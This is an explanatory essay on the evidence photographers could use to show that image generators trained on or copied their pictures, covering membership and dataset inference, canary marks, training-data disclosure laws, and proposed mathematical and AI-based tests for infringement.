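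Suppose a photographer uses a test that detects 5 per cent of training pictures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of others. From what she knows about the company, she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it trained on her lighthouse photograph. Imagine 10,000 photographs in the same position:

| | Trained on | Not trained on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive results | 50 | 90 | 140 |
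| Negative results | 950 | 8,910 | 9,860 |

If her photograph tests positive, the probability that the model was trained on it rises from 10 per cent to 50/140, or about 36 per cent, so it is still more likely than not that the company did not use it. A negative result lowers the probability only slightly, from 10 per cent to 9.6.

Other evidence can make the same result much more persuasive. If a match in LAION had already raised the probability that the model was trained on the photograph to 50 per cent, a positive test would take it to 83 per cent. But this depends on the false positive rate. If that rate were actually 5 per cent instead of 1, the test would flag photographs equally often whether or not the model was trained on them, and a positive result would prove nothing.

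Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests for whether an item was in a model's training set often flag items that merely resemble something in it. In their hypothetical case, an investigator presents a positive result to a judge or jury, and the company responds by showing how often the test is wrong on similar items. This could be a serious problem for photographs. If twenty people photographed the lighthouse from the same car park and the company trained on one of their pictures, a test might flag all twenty.

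### Testing a collection

A stock agency or a photographer with a large archive can combine many weak signals. Dubiński and colleagues designed their method, called CDI, for this purpose. The general technique is known as dataset inference, and CDI works as follows:

1. The photographer supplies published pictures that she thinks the company used, and an equal number of unpublished pictures of the same kind.
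2. Software measures the model's behaviour on each picture in several ways. In one of them, it destroys the fifth of the compressed picture that affects the model's error most and measures how well the model restores it.
3. A simple statistical model learns from four-fifths of the pictures which measurements best separate published from unpublished ones. It then scores the remaining fifth. The software repeats this five times, so that every picture receives a score.
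4. A standard significance test compares the average scores. The method reports that the company used the collection only if a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

The number of published pictures needed varied widely between models. The table shows seven of the eight models and their training sets.

| Model | Training set | Published pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
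| U-ViT, text-to-image, deeper version | COCO, 80,000 pictures | 70 |
| U-ViT, text-to-image | COCO | 200 |
| DiT, 512 pixels | ImageNet, 1.28 million pictures | 1,000 |
| DiT, 256 pixels | ImageNet | 2,000 |
| U-ViT, 512 pixels | ImageNet | 2,000 |
| U-ViT, 256 pixels | ImageNet | 3,000 |
| LDM, 256 pixels | ImageNet | 6,000 |

The figure of 70 in the paper's abstract comes from the easiest case. The method generally needed more pictures for models with larger training sets, so 70 or even 6,000 may not be enough for a commercial generator trained on billions. For some models, the method still worked when the company had used only a fifth of the suspected pictures, which is useful because developers filter their data.

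With enough pictures, CDI improves greatly on single-photograph tests. If it detected nearly every collection that a company had used and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, a positive result would raise the probability that the company had used a particular collection from 10 per cent to about 92 per cent.

The tester also needs the model's noise predictions at chosen noise levels and, for some of the measurements, access to its internal workings. An ordinary subscription to a commercial website provides only finished pictures. Dubiński and colleagues expect a trusted third party to run the test during a legal dispute, so a photographer may need a court order for access to the model, and at that stage it might be simpler to ask for the training data instead.

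### The missing comparison set

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that these tests can't provide convincing evidence about commercial models. To find out how often a test wrongly flags a disputed picture, researchers would have to train the same model many times without that picture and count how often the test still flagged it. Outsiders don't have the full training set, and retraining a large model is too expensive anyway. Researchers therefore run the test on other pictures that they know the model wasn't trained on, but this doesn't measure how often the test would wrongly flag the disputed one.

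One common choice for comparison is material published after the company collected its data. But newer photographs differ from older ones in fashions, cars and cameras, and a model may respond to those differences. Choosing pictures from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this problem, but the test then covers only a narrow period, and the company may have collected that kind of picture long before the official date.

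CDI's solution is to use the owner's unpublished work. Zhang and colleagues object that published and unpublished work differ in quality, which is certainly true of photographers, who publish their best frames. They also point out that publishing a work changes what other people put on the internet. For example, a model trained on everything except the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to a name J.K. Rowling had considered and rejected, because so many other pages mention him. Similarly, if the photograph with the white chair became popular and people imitated it, a model trained only on the imitations might do better on the original than on her unpublished frames.

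Dubiński and colleagues checked for false positives by running CDI on pictures that none of the models had trained on, and the results were far from significant. But they took both groups of pictures from the same standard test sets, so the groups were alike from the start. The check shows that the statistics work when the comparison is fair, but not that a photographer's archive supplies a fair comparison. An agency that had chosen at random which pictures to publish would come closer to supplying one, though I doubt that any agency has done so.

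A newer method, described in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026), replaces the unpublished pictures with generated ones. It uses a different type of generator to make a variation of each suspected photograph. The company cannot have trained on these new pictures, so they serve as the comparison set. The real photographs are passed through the same autoencoder as the variations, so that both groups show the same traces of processing. The method then estimates what share of the collection the company used.

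For one model and 1,000 pictures, the estimates were wrong by about six percentage points on average, and the process took less than 43 minutes on a single high-end chip. An older approach, which trains imitations of the model for comparison, would have needed more than 1,500 hours for each imitation. However, the experiments left out collections that the company had not used at all, so the method is better suited to measuring how much a company copied than to proving that it copied anything. All five models were also trained on the same public dataset, ImageNet.

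If 1,000 photographers each run a test with a 1 per cent false positive rate against a company that used none of their work, about ten will get a positive result. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* describes a benchmark in which a method that seemed reliable for one claimant produced false claims when many owners tested the same model. A company may also alter its data or model to defeat a known test. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) treats resistance to such manipulation as a requirement for evidence in court, though its experiments concern text.

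### Marking photographs in advance

Besides extraction, Zhang and colleagues accept watermarks and "canaries" as proof, but an owner has to add these before the company collects the data.

To use a canary, a photographer could prepare 1,000 faint dot patterns, choose one at random and add it to her photograph before uploading it. Later, she measures the model's error on the photograph with each pattern and ranks the results. If the model never trained on the marked photograph, her pattern is equally likely to appear anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it comes in the top ten is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. In general, if there are N patterns and she counts a place in the top k as a positive result, the false positive rate is at most k/N.

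This method supplies the missing comparison set, because the 999 patterns the photographer didn't choose are a fair comparison by design. She should record her choice with someone independent so that nobody can accuse her of picking the pattern afterwards. The mark also has to survive when a developer shrinks the picture, and she still needs access to the model's errors. The method can't help with photographs that have already spread across the web without a mark.

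### What disclosure laws require

Several governments have or are considering laws that require developers to publish information about their training data. These laws could save photographers much of the work of finding out whether a model was trained on their pictures, but so far they mostly make developers identify datasets and websites, not individual pictures.

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission treats large text-to-image models as general-purpose models. Under the template the Commission issued in July 2025, the developer has to name the large public datasets it used, describe its licensed, user-supplied and synthetic data in general terms, and list the top 10 per cent of the web domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies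 can list fewer domains.

If the training-data summary required by the EU AI Act lists LAION-5B, a photographer can search that dataset for her pictures. If it lists a big stock site that sells her work, she knows the company took content from the site, but not whether it took hers. Her own website, with a few hundred pictures, is unlikely to be in the top 10 per cent of scraped domains that the summary lists. The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start enforcing the duty in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

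California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of items, the dates of collection, and whether the data includes copyrighted material. The developer of an image generator can truthfully answer "yes" to the last item without listing the works, because the law doesn't require a list. The law also sets no specific penalty.

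Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets and compel speech. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. The trade secrets argument is weaker against the general descriptions that AB 2013 accepts than it would be against a detailed list of sources. A detailed list would be more useful to photographers, but companies also have better reasons to keep one secret.

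In the United Kingdom, the House of Lords repeatedly tried to add a transparency duty to what became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The government resisted and promised a report instead. In that report, published in March 2026, it no longer favoured its earlier plan to let companies train on works unless the owners opted out. It preferred to develop good practice on transparency with industry before considering a legal duty. British photographers therefore get more information from the EU's summaries than from UK rules.

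Two bills in the US Congress would go further. The CLEAR Act, which two senators introduced in February 2026, would require developers to notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works in their training data. The TRAIN Act, reintroduced in the Senate in July 2025, would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used her work obtain a subpoena from a court clerk without first filing a lawsuit. The developer would then have to provide copies of the relevant training material or records sufficient to identify the works. Of all these measures, the TRAIN Act would help an individual photographer most, because she could ask about one picture without paying for a search through 100 terabytes.

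### Presuming that a company used the photograph

A right to ask what a model was trained on is of little use if the developer can ignore the request. Under the TRAIN Act, if a developer failed to comply with a subpoena, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer showed otherwise. In March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution supporting a similar presumption against developers who don't meet their transparency duties. French senators proposed a broader version in December 2025, under which a court would presume that a developer had used a work whenever some indication made that plausible.

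The argument for a presumption is that only the developer knows what it downloaded. It can search its own records at a modest cost, while the photographer may be unable to search them at all. A presumption would also give developers a reason to keep records. At present, a careful inventory gives a company's opponents useful evidence, while a company without one can truthfully say it doesn't know what it used. Rule 37(e) does little about this because it covers the loss of evidence a company had a duty to keep, not records it never made.

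Developers object that they would have to prove a photograph is absent from billions of pictures. They can easily search for an exact file, but could hardly guarantee that their data contains no cropped or recoloured version. They would also have to answer requests, perhaps in enormous numbers, from people whose work they never used. A company that had deleted its data for good reasons, such as privacy, might be unable to rebut the presumption even if it had never used the photograph.

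These objections are strongest against the French version, since almost any photograph on the open web could plausibly be in a training set. The Ninth Circuit abandoned the inverse ratio rule partly because access had become so easy to show, and presuming that everything online was used would raise the same worry. The objections are weaker against a presumption that applies only when a developer refuses to answer a specific request. A fair rule might also require the photographer to show that her picture was publicly available when the developer collected its data, and accept a documented search as a sufficient answer.

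A presumption that the photographer's picture was used in training would help her prove access, and perhaps copying in fact, but a court would still have to decide whether the training was lawful and whether an output was too similar to her picture.

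## Mathematical tests proposed for infringement

Even with proof that a company trained on a photograph, someone still has to decide whether an output derives from it and whether the output takes too much. Judges and jurors do this largely by eye. Computer scientists have proposed several calculations to assist or replace them:

| Method | What it measures | Legal element it could serve | What it needs |
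|---|---|---|---|
| Near access-freeness | How much likelier an output is than it would be from a model trained without the photograph | Copying in fact | A second model, and both models' probabilities |
| Derivation similarity | How much easier the photograph makes it to produce the output | Substantial similarity | Both pictures, and a ruling on which elements are protected |
| Training data attribution | How much one photograph influenced an output | Copying in fact | Usually the model weights and training images |
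| AI similarity judging | How alike an AI model considers two pictures | Substantial similarity | Both pictures |

No court appears to have relied on any of them.

### A model trained without the photograph

The best-known proposal comes from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. It starts from the rule that independent creation is lawful. If a generator trained without the lighthouse photograph would produce a certain picture about as often as the real generator does, the photograph probably isn't the reason for the picture. They call the model trained without the photograph "safe", and they call a generator near access-free if it stays close to the safe model in this sense:

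p(y|x) ≤ 2^k · safe(y|x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an output, and p(y|x) is the probability that the real generator produces y when given x. The condition must hold for every possible output and for every copyrighted work, each with its own safe model. If k is 0, no output can be more likely than under the safe model. If k is 1, an output can be up to twice as likely, and if k is 10, up to about a thousand times as likely.

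Because the limit applies to each output, it also applies to any group of outputs, such as all the pictures substantially similar to the photograph. If the safe model would produce one of these pictures once in a billion attempts and k is 10, the real generator produces one at most about once in a million attempts. Courts use several definitions of similarity, and the formula works with any of them.

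Training a separate safe model for every photograph would mean training billions of models. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training set in half and train one model on each half. If every photograph appears only once, one of the two models is safe for it. The software then takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

In this example, the lighthouse photograph is in the first half of the data, and the prompt has only three possible outputs:

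| | Near copy of the photograph | Second lighthouse | Third lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Second model | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Smaller probability | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Divided by the total, 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

The first model has memorised the photograph and returns a near copy half the time. The combined generator returns a near copy about one time in fifty, while the other two lighthouses remain common because both models can make them. No output is more than 1/0.51, or 1.96, times as likely from the combined generator as from either model, so k, the base-2 logarithm of 1.96, is about 0.97.

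Nobody can list every picture a real generator might produce, so Vyas and colleagues also designed a filter. It takes pictures from a model trained on all the data and rejects any that are more than 2^k times as likely as they would be from at least one of the models trained on half the data. They tested it on a small model trained on CIFAR-10 and many copies of two extra pictures. The unfiltered model often reproduced the extra pictures. The filter rejected 3.5 per cent of the outputs, and the researchers found no copies among 2,000 that passed.

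The filter gave a good practical result, but it used a k of 500, and 2^500 has 151 digits. Vyas and colleagues argue that the limit may still be meaningful, because a safe model would produce an exact copy of a given CIFAR-10 picture with a probability of only about 2^−7680. They acknowledge that this argument covers only exact copies. A safe model is far more likely to produce some picture that a court would consider substantially similar, and if that probability is 2^−500 or more, the formula doesn't limit how often the real generator produces one.

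*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) proves this point in general and applies it to a published text system. At the designers' settings, the system's limit guaranteed nothing about any of the 758 protected passages tested. Memorisation makes the problem worse, according to *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), because a sharp spike in one model's probabilities can make k very large.

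Vijayavallabh proposes a simpler method, in which the safe model alone generates several outputs and software chooses the best. With eight candidates, no output can be more than eight times as likely as it would be in a single attempt, so k is 3 however large the output is. The experiments used text, but the proof would also apply to pictures from a generator trained only on licensed photographs. However, the results can't be better than the safe model's best attempts.

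### Duplicates and fragments

The two-model method fails if copies of the photograph end up in both halves of the data. Both models might then return a near copy half the time, so the smaller of their two probabilities would also be 0.50. For a photograph that appears m times, Vyas and colleagues divide the data into m + 1 parts, so that at least one part lacks it. A picture on 100 websites would require 101 models, each trained on less than 1 per cent of the data. Most of the pictures that models memorise are duplicated in the data, so photographers most need the method for the pictures that require the most models.

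Removing identical files first would help, but a developer would also have to find crops, collages and painted versions. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince. A model trained on the portraits could reproduce Lynn Goldsmith's protected expression even if her photograph was never in the training set. A supposedly safe model that left out only her photograph could do the same.

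They make a similar point about fragments, since a model might learn parts of a work from several sources. In principle, the formula covers fragments because it applies to any group of outputs, including all pictures that contain the white chair in its pool. But a safe model is more likely to produce a chair in a pool by chance than the entire photograph. A value of k that effectively rules out a copy of the photograph may therefore still allow a copy of the chair.

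### Repeated attempts and descriptive prompts

The limit also applies to each output separately. In the three-picture example, a user who tries 50 times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one near copy. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) describes an artificial model whose k can be as small as one likes, and proves that a user who sends it enough prompts can still reconstruct the entire training set, because each answer reveals a little about that set.

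Cohen also discusses an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators with this kind of protection. Repeated sampling raised the success rate from 0.40 to 13.64 per cent when they used a picture's original caption as the prompt, and from 8.52 to 77.36 per cent when they used optimised prompts. Their filter differed from the published one, so the experiment isn't conclusive. They also picked the output closest to a picture they already had. A user who does that is looking for a copy, so it seems reasonable to blame the user more than the generator.

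Descriptive prompts are a more serious problem because innocent users might write them. Suppose someone supplies only ideas, asking for a white chair in a shallow pool below a lighthouse, and the first model always responds with the memorised photograph. Its probabilities are now 1, 0 and 0, while the second model's are still 0.01, 0.54 and 0.45. The smaller values are 0.01, 0 and 0, and rescaling turns the 0.01 into 1. The combined generator therefore returns a near copy every time, although the second model would do so only once in a hundred attempts. The formula still holds, because k has risen to about 6.6 and 2^6.6 × 0.01 is about 1, but a probability limit of 1 rules nothing out.

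A user might also upload the photograph and ask for a copy. The safe model would be as likely as the real one to produce it, so the generator passes the test. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor. That may be fair to the company, but the output is still a copy of the photograph.

### Whether access is the right question

Elkin-Koren and colleagues object more broadly that near access-freeness restricts every kind of influence, including borrowed ideas and parodies that copyright allows. If only one photographer had ever put a kitchen chair in the sea, a safe model would almost never generate that scene. A generator that learned the idea from her photograph and used it in a completely different picture could fail the test, although the picture would probably be lawful under *Rentmeester*.

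The test can also be too lenient. Cohen quotes Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's criticism that it is no defence to say "you would have copied the work from somewhere else", and agrees that a company could not defend itself this way. If the output is substantially similar to a photograph in the training set, the company had access to that photograph, whatever a safe model would have done.

Cohen nevertheless calls the charge of reducing copyright to privacy a "straw man", because nobody proposes replacing all of copyright law with a formula. A preventive method can block some lawful images and still be useful if it reliably blocks the unlawful ones. That seems right. Developers could use near access-freeness to make infringing outputs rarer, though it would not give judges a way to decide whether a particular output infringes.

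The underlying comparison might still help to prove copying in fact. In the three-picture example, the model trained on the photograph is 50 times as likely to produce the near copy as the other model, which is good evidence that the photograph caused it. A photographer could get such evidence only if a company trained a second model and disclosed both models' probabilities. Vyas and colleagues left open whether courts would accept their approach.

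The economists Liang and Lu (2026) propose in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* that an output infringes a work if the generator could not have produced the output without that work in its training data. They want the law to deal better with imitation of style. But their rule could give someone who photographed a chair in the sea control over that idea, while a photographer whose picture resembles many others would get very little protection.

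Their rule might also stop restricting generators as the supply of human work grows. In their mathematical model, this happens if extremely unusual works are rare enough, because the generator eventually stops depending on any single work. If such works remain fairly common, the rule can keep restricting what the generator produces.

### Cohen's clean-room users

Cohen's alternative protects users who would be unlikely to copy without access to the original. It borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers work from a description of a product's functions without seeing the product, so that what they build is their own. Cohen imagines a user working with a generator trained without a given photograph or anything derived from it. The user counts as blameless if the chance of producing something substantially similar to the photograph in that setting is below some small number, β. A good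 training method should then keep that user's chance of copying low with the real generator. This requirement covers everything the user does, including repeated attempts and descriptive prompts.

Cohen proves such a guarantee for training with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one training item can affect the result. The training set must also be "golden", meaning that it contains at most one item derived from any copyrighted work. Leaving out some small terms, the chance of copying is then at most

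e^ε · N · β

where N is the number of copyrighted works in the data, and a smaller ε means stricter privacy. With ε = 5, 20,000 photographs and a user whose β is one in a billion, the limit is about 0.3 per cent. With two billion photographs it comes to about 300, which is no limit at all because a probability can't exceed 1.

Cohen accepts that nobody could assemble a golden dataset large enough to train a big generator from scratch, but thinks one with tens of thousands of items may be feasible, which could be enough to adapt an existing generator. A second weakness is that nobody, including the user, can check whether the user is blameless. Cohen therefore suggests a simpler rule, under which the company would cover a user's liability if the copied work appeared too often in its training data. Experts could establish this by examining the data.

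### How much the original helps

*Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) proposes a test for substantial similarity that compares the lengths of two computer programs. The photographer submits the shortest program she can find that produces the disputed picture using her photograph. The defendant submits the shortest one he can find that produces it without the photograph's protected elements. Both programs can use the unprotected elements of the two pictures, and any background material the parties agree on, without adding to their length.

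A program's score is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. Including the steps discourages trying every possible picture until one matches. Derivation similarity is the score of the defendant's program minus the score of the photographer's.

Suppose each picture takes up 50 kilobytes, or 400,000 bits. If the output is the lighthouse photograph made slightly darker, the photographer's program only has to load her picture and darken it, which might take 1,000 bits. The defendant's program has to describe nearly the whole picture, so the difference in length is close to 399,000 bits. If the pictures share only a lighthouse at dusk, which doesn't count toward either program's length, each program needs about 400,000 bits and the difference is near zero.

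Vyas and colleagues point out that this is closely related to near access-freeness. An image with a probability of 0.50 takes one bit to describe, and an image with a probability of 0.01 takes about 6.6 bits. In the three-picture example, training on the photograph therefore shortens the description of the near copy by about 5.6 bits.

Scheffler and colleagues applied their measure to past cases and reported that its results matched the courts' decisions. In *Feist*, for example, both programs would have to specify which names and numbers to take from a longer list, and the earlier directory's unoriginal arrangement wouldn't help. In a case about jewelled bee pins, the size and shape of the bee largely determined where the jewels could go.

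This support is limited. The researchers estimated the lengths of the programs instead of writing them. The defendant won on the disputed point in all six cases they worked through, so the cases don't show that the measure would identify an infringer. None of the six involved photographs.

Photographs are difficult for the measure because texture takes up most of the bits in a picture file. The position, size and angle of the chair and tower might take only a few hundred bits. A re-creation that keeps the composition but has new rocks and water would therefore score very low, although an English judge found infringement on roughly those facts in *Temple Island*. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that the measure works badly when both programs are long. They propose letting the claimant concede material until the dispute concerns a small part of the work.

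The photographer could concede the textures and compare only the layouts, but the result would then depend on how the parties describe a layout. The judge would also have to decide which elements are protected before anyone could calculate the score, and then decide how high a score amounts to infringement. The approach does allow for the difference between ideas and expression, contrary to the criticism by Elkin-Koren and colleagues, but it relies on the court to separate the two. Its main benefit may be that it makes claimants be precise. EVOX, which has listed different shared features in different suits, would have to commit to one list in each comparison.

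### Tracing an output to training photographs

Researchers in training data attribution try to identify the training images that most influenced a particular output. The method in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) adds noise to the output and estimates how differently the model would process the noisy picture if one photograph had been left out of its training data. A large difference means the photograph had a large influence. Membership inference tests only whether the photograph was in the training set.

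Retraining the model without each photograph in turn is impossible at full scale, so researchers usually estimate each photograph's effect from gradients, which describe how training on it would change the model's weights. Computing gradients for every training image at several noise levels can take almost as much computation as training the model. The 2026 paper reduces this computation by training a smaller model to estimate influence from the generator's internal calculations.

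*Concept-TRAK* (2025) traces the source of a single concept in a picture instead of the whole picture. This would suit an output assembled from recognisable fragments, such as a chair and a lighthouse, because an expert could look for the source of each one separately.

A third approach compares descriptions of the images. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2025) uses AI models to turn each picture into a network of simple statements, such as "chair stands in pool", and looks for matches. This is much easier to explain to a jury than gradients. But such statements mostly express ideas, which copyright does not protect, and a photograph the image generator never trained on could match equally well.

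Attribution is at best evidence of copying in fact, because a photograph may have influenced only the colour of the sky. A ranking can also mislead, since some photograph always comes first even if its influence was tiny. Conversely, if the training set contains 100 copies of a photograph, removing one changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score although together they determined the output.

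### AI models as judges

Pixel distances and learned similarity scores can't separate protected elements from unprotected ones. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *CopyJudge* with GPT-4o, an AI model that accepts pictures and text. GPT-4o first describes each picture's composition, themes, colours and textures, then removes whatever it considers unprotectable. Three copies of the model score the similarity of the remaining elements on a scale from 0 to 1. They see one another's scores and reasons and may revise their own scores for up to five rounds. Another copy then gives the final score.

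The table compares CopyJudge's accuracy with that of two existing methods:

| Test pictures | CopyJudge | SSCD | PDF-Emb |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Rep, 4,000 pairs rated by people | 75.67% | 43.65% | 79.90% |
| Cartoon characters, 60 pictures | 91.67% | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Artworks, 60 pictures | 93.33% | 90.00% | 81.67% |

The D-Rep result is less impressive than it looks. People had rated each pair's similarity from 0 to 5, and Liu and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 as infringement. Their reported scores imply that about 27 per cent of the pairs were rated that high, so a program that always answered "no infringement" would have been right about 73 per cent of the time. CopyJudge seems to have missed about half of the pairs rated 4 or 5. PDF-Emb did slightly better on this test, but it had been trained on other pairs from the same collection.

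With cartoon characters, CopyJudge got 55 of 60 right and SSCD got 35, but with artworks CopyJudge led by only two pictures. The researchers had picked the infringing and non-infringing examples themselves, and probably left out the borderline cases that people take to court. In all three tests the correct answers came from human ratings or the researchers' own choices, so the accuracy figures don't show how often CopyJudge's results would match a court's.

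Liu and colleagues also used CopyJudge to rewrite prompts so that the outputs would be less likely to infringe. For 200 memorised images, the average infringement score fell from 0.869 to 0.468. CopyJudge also produced those scores, so some of the drop may come from images that score lower without being any less likely to infringe.

Models newer than GPT-4o may still have trouble following a legal test. *VisionQ* (2026) evaluated 21 AI judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on how well they applied a named criterion when comparing pictures from computer vision research. Six of the judges kept 86 to 97 per cent of their accuracy when asked only which picture was better overall, so the criterion had made little difference. The six also changed some answers when the options appeared in a different order. If the criterion makes as little difference in copyright comparisons, an AI judge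 told to ignore the lighthouse and the dusk may still be influenced by them.

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested AI models that judge how similar texts are under EU law, and found them more reliable for very similar or very different texts than for borderline ones. The tests used specially written examples, so they don't establish that the scores would match a court's judgment.

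*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* describes a screening method that doesn't need an AI judge. It finds the closest human-made picture to each output and flags the output if the match is closer than 99 per cent of the closest matches among human works in the same style. By design, about 1 per cent of the human works would also be flagged. An agency could sensibly use this method to choose, from a million generated pictures, the few hundred that a lawyer should examine. However, the search covered 2,500 human pictures, so it would miss an output copied from any other photograph.

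In an American court, an expert who relied on an AI judge would face questions about its error rate, which the court may consider before admitting scientific evidence. In the Ninth Circuit, the expert could use the AI judge only for the extrinsic test.
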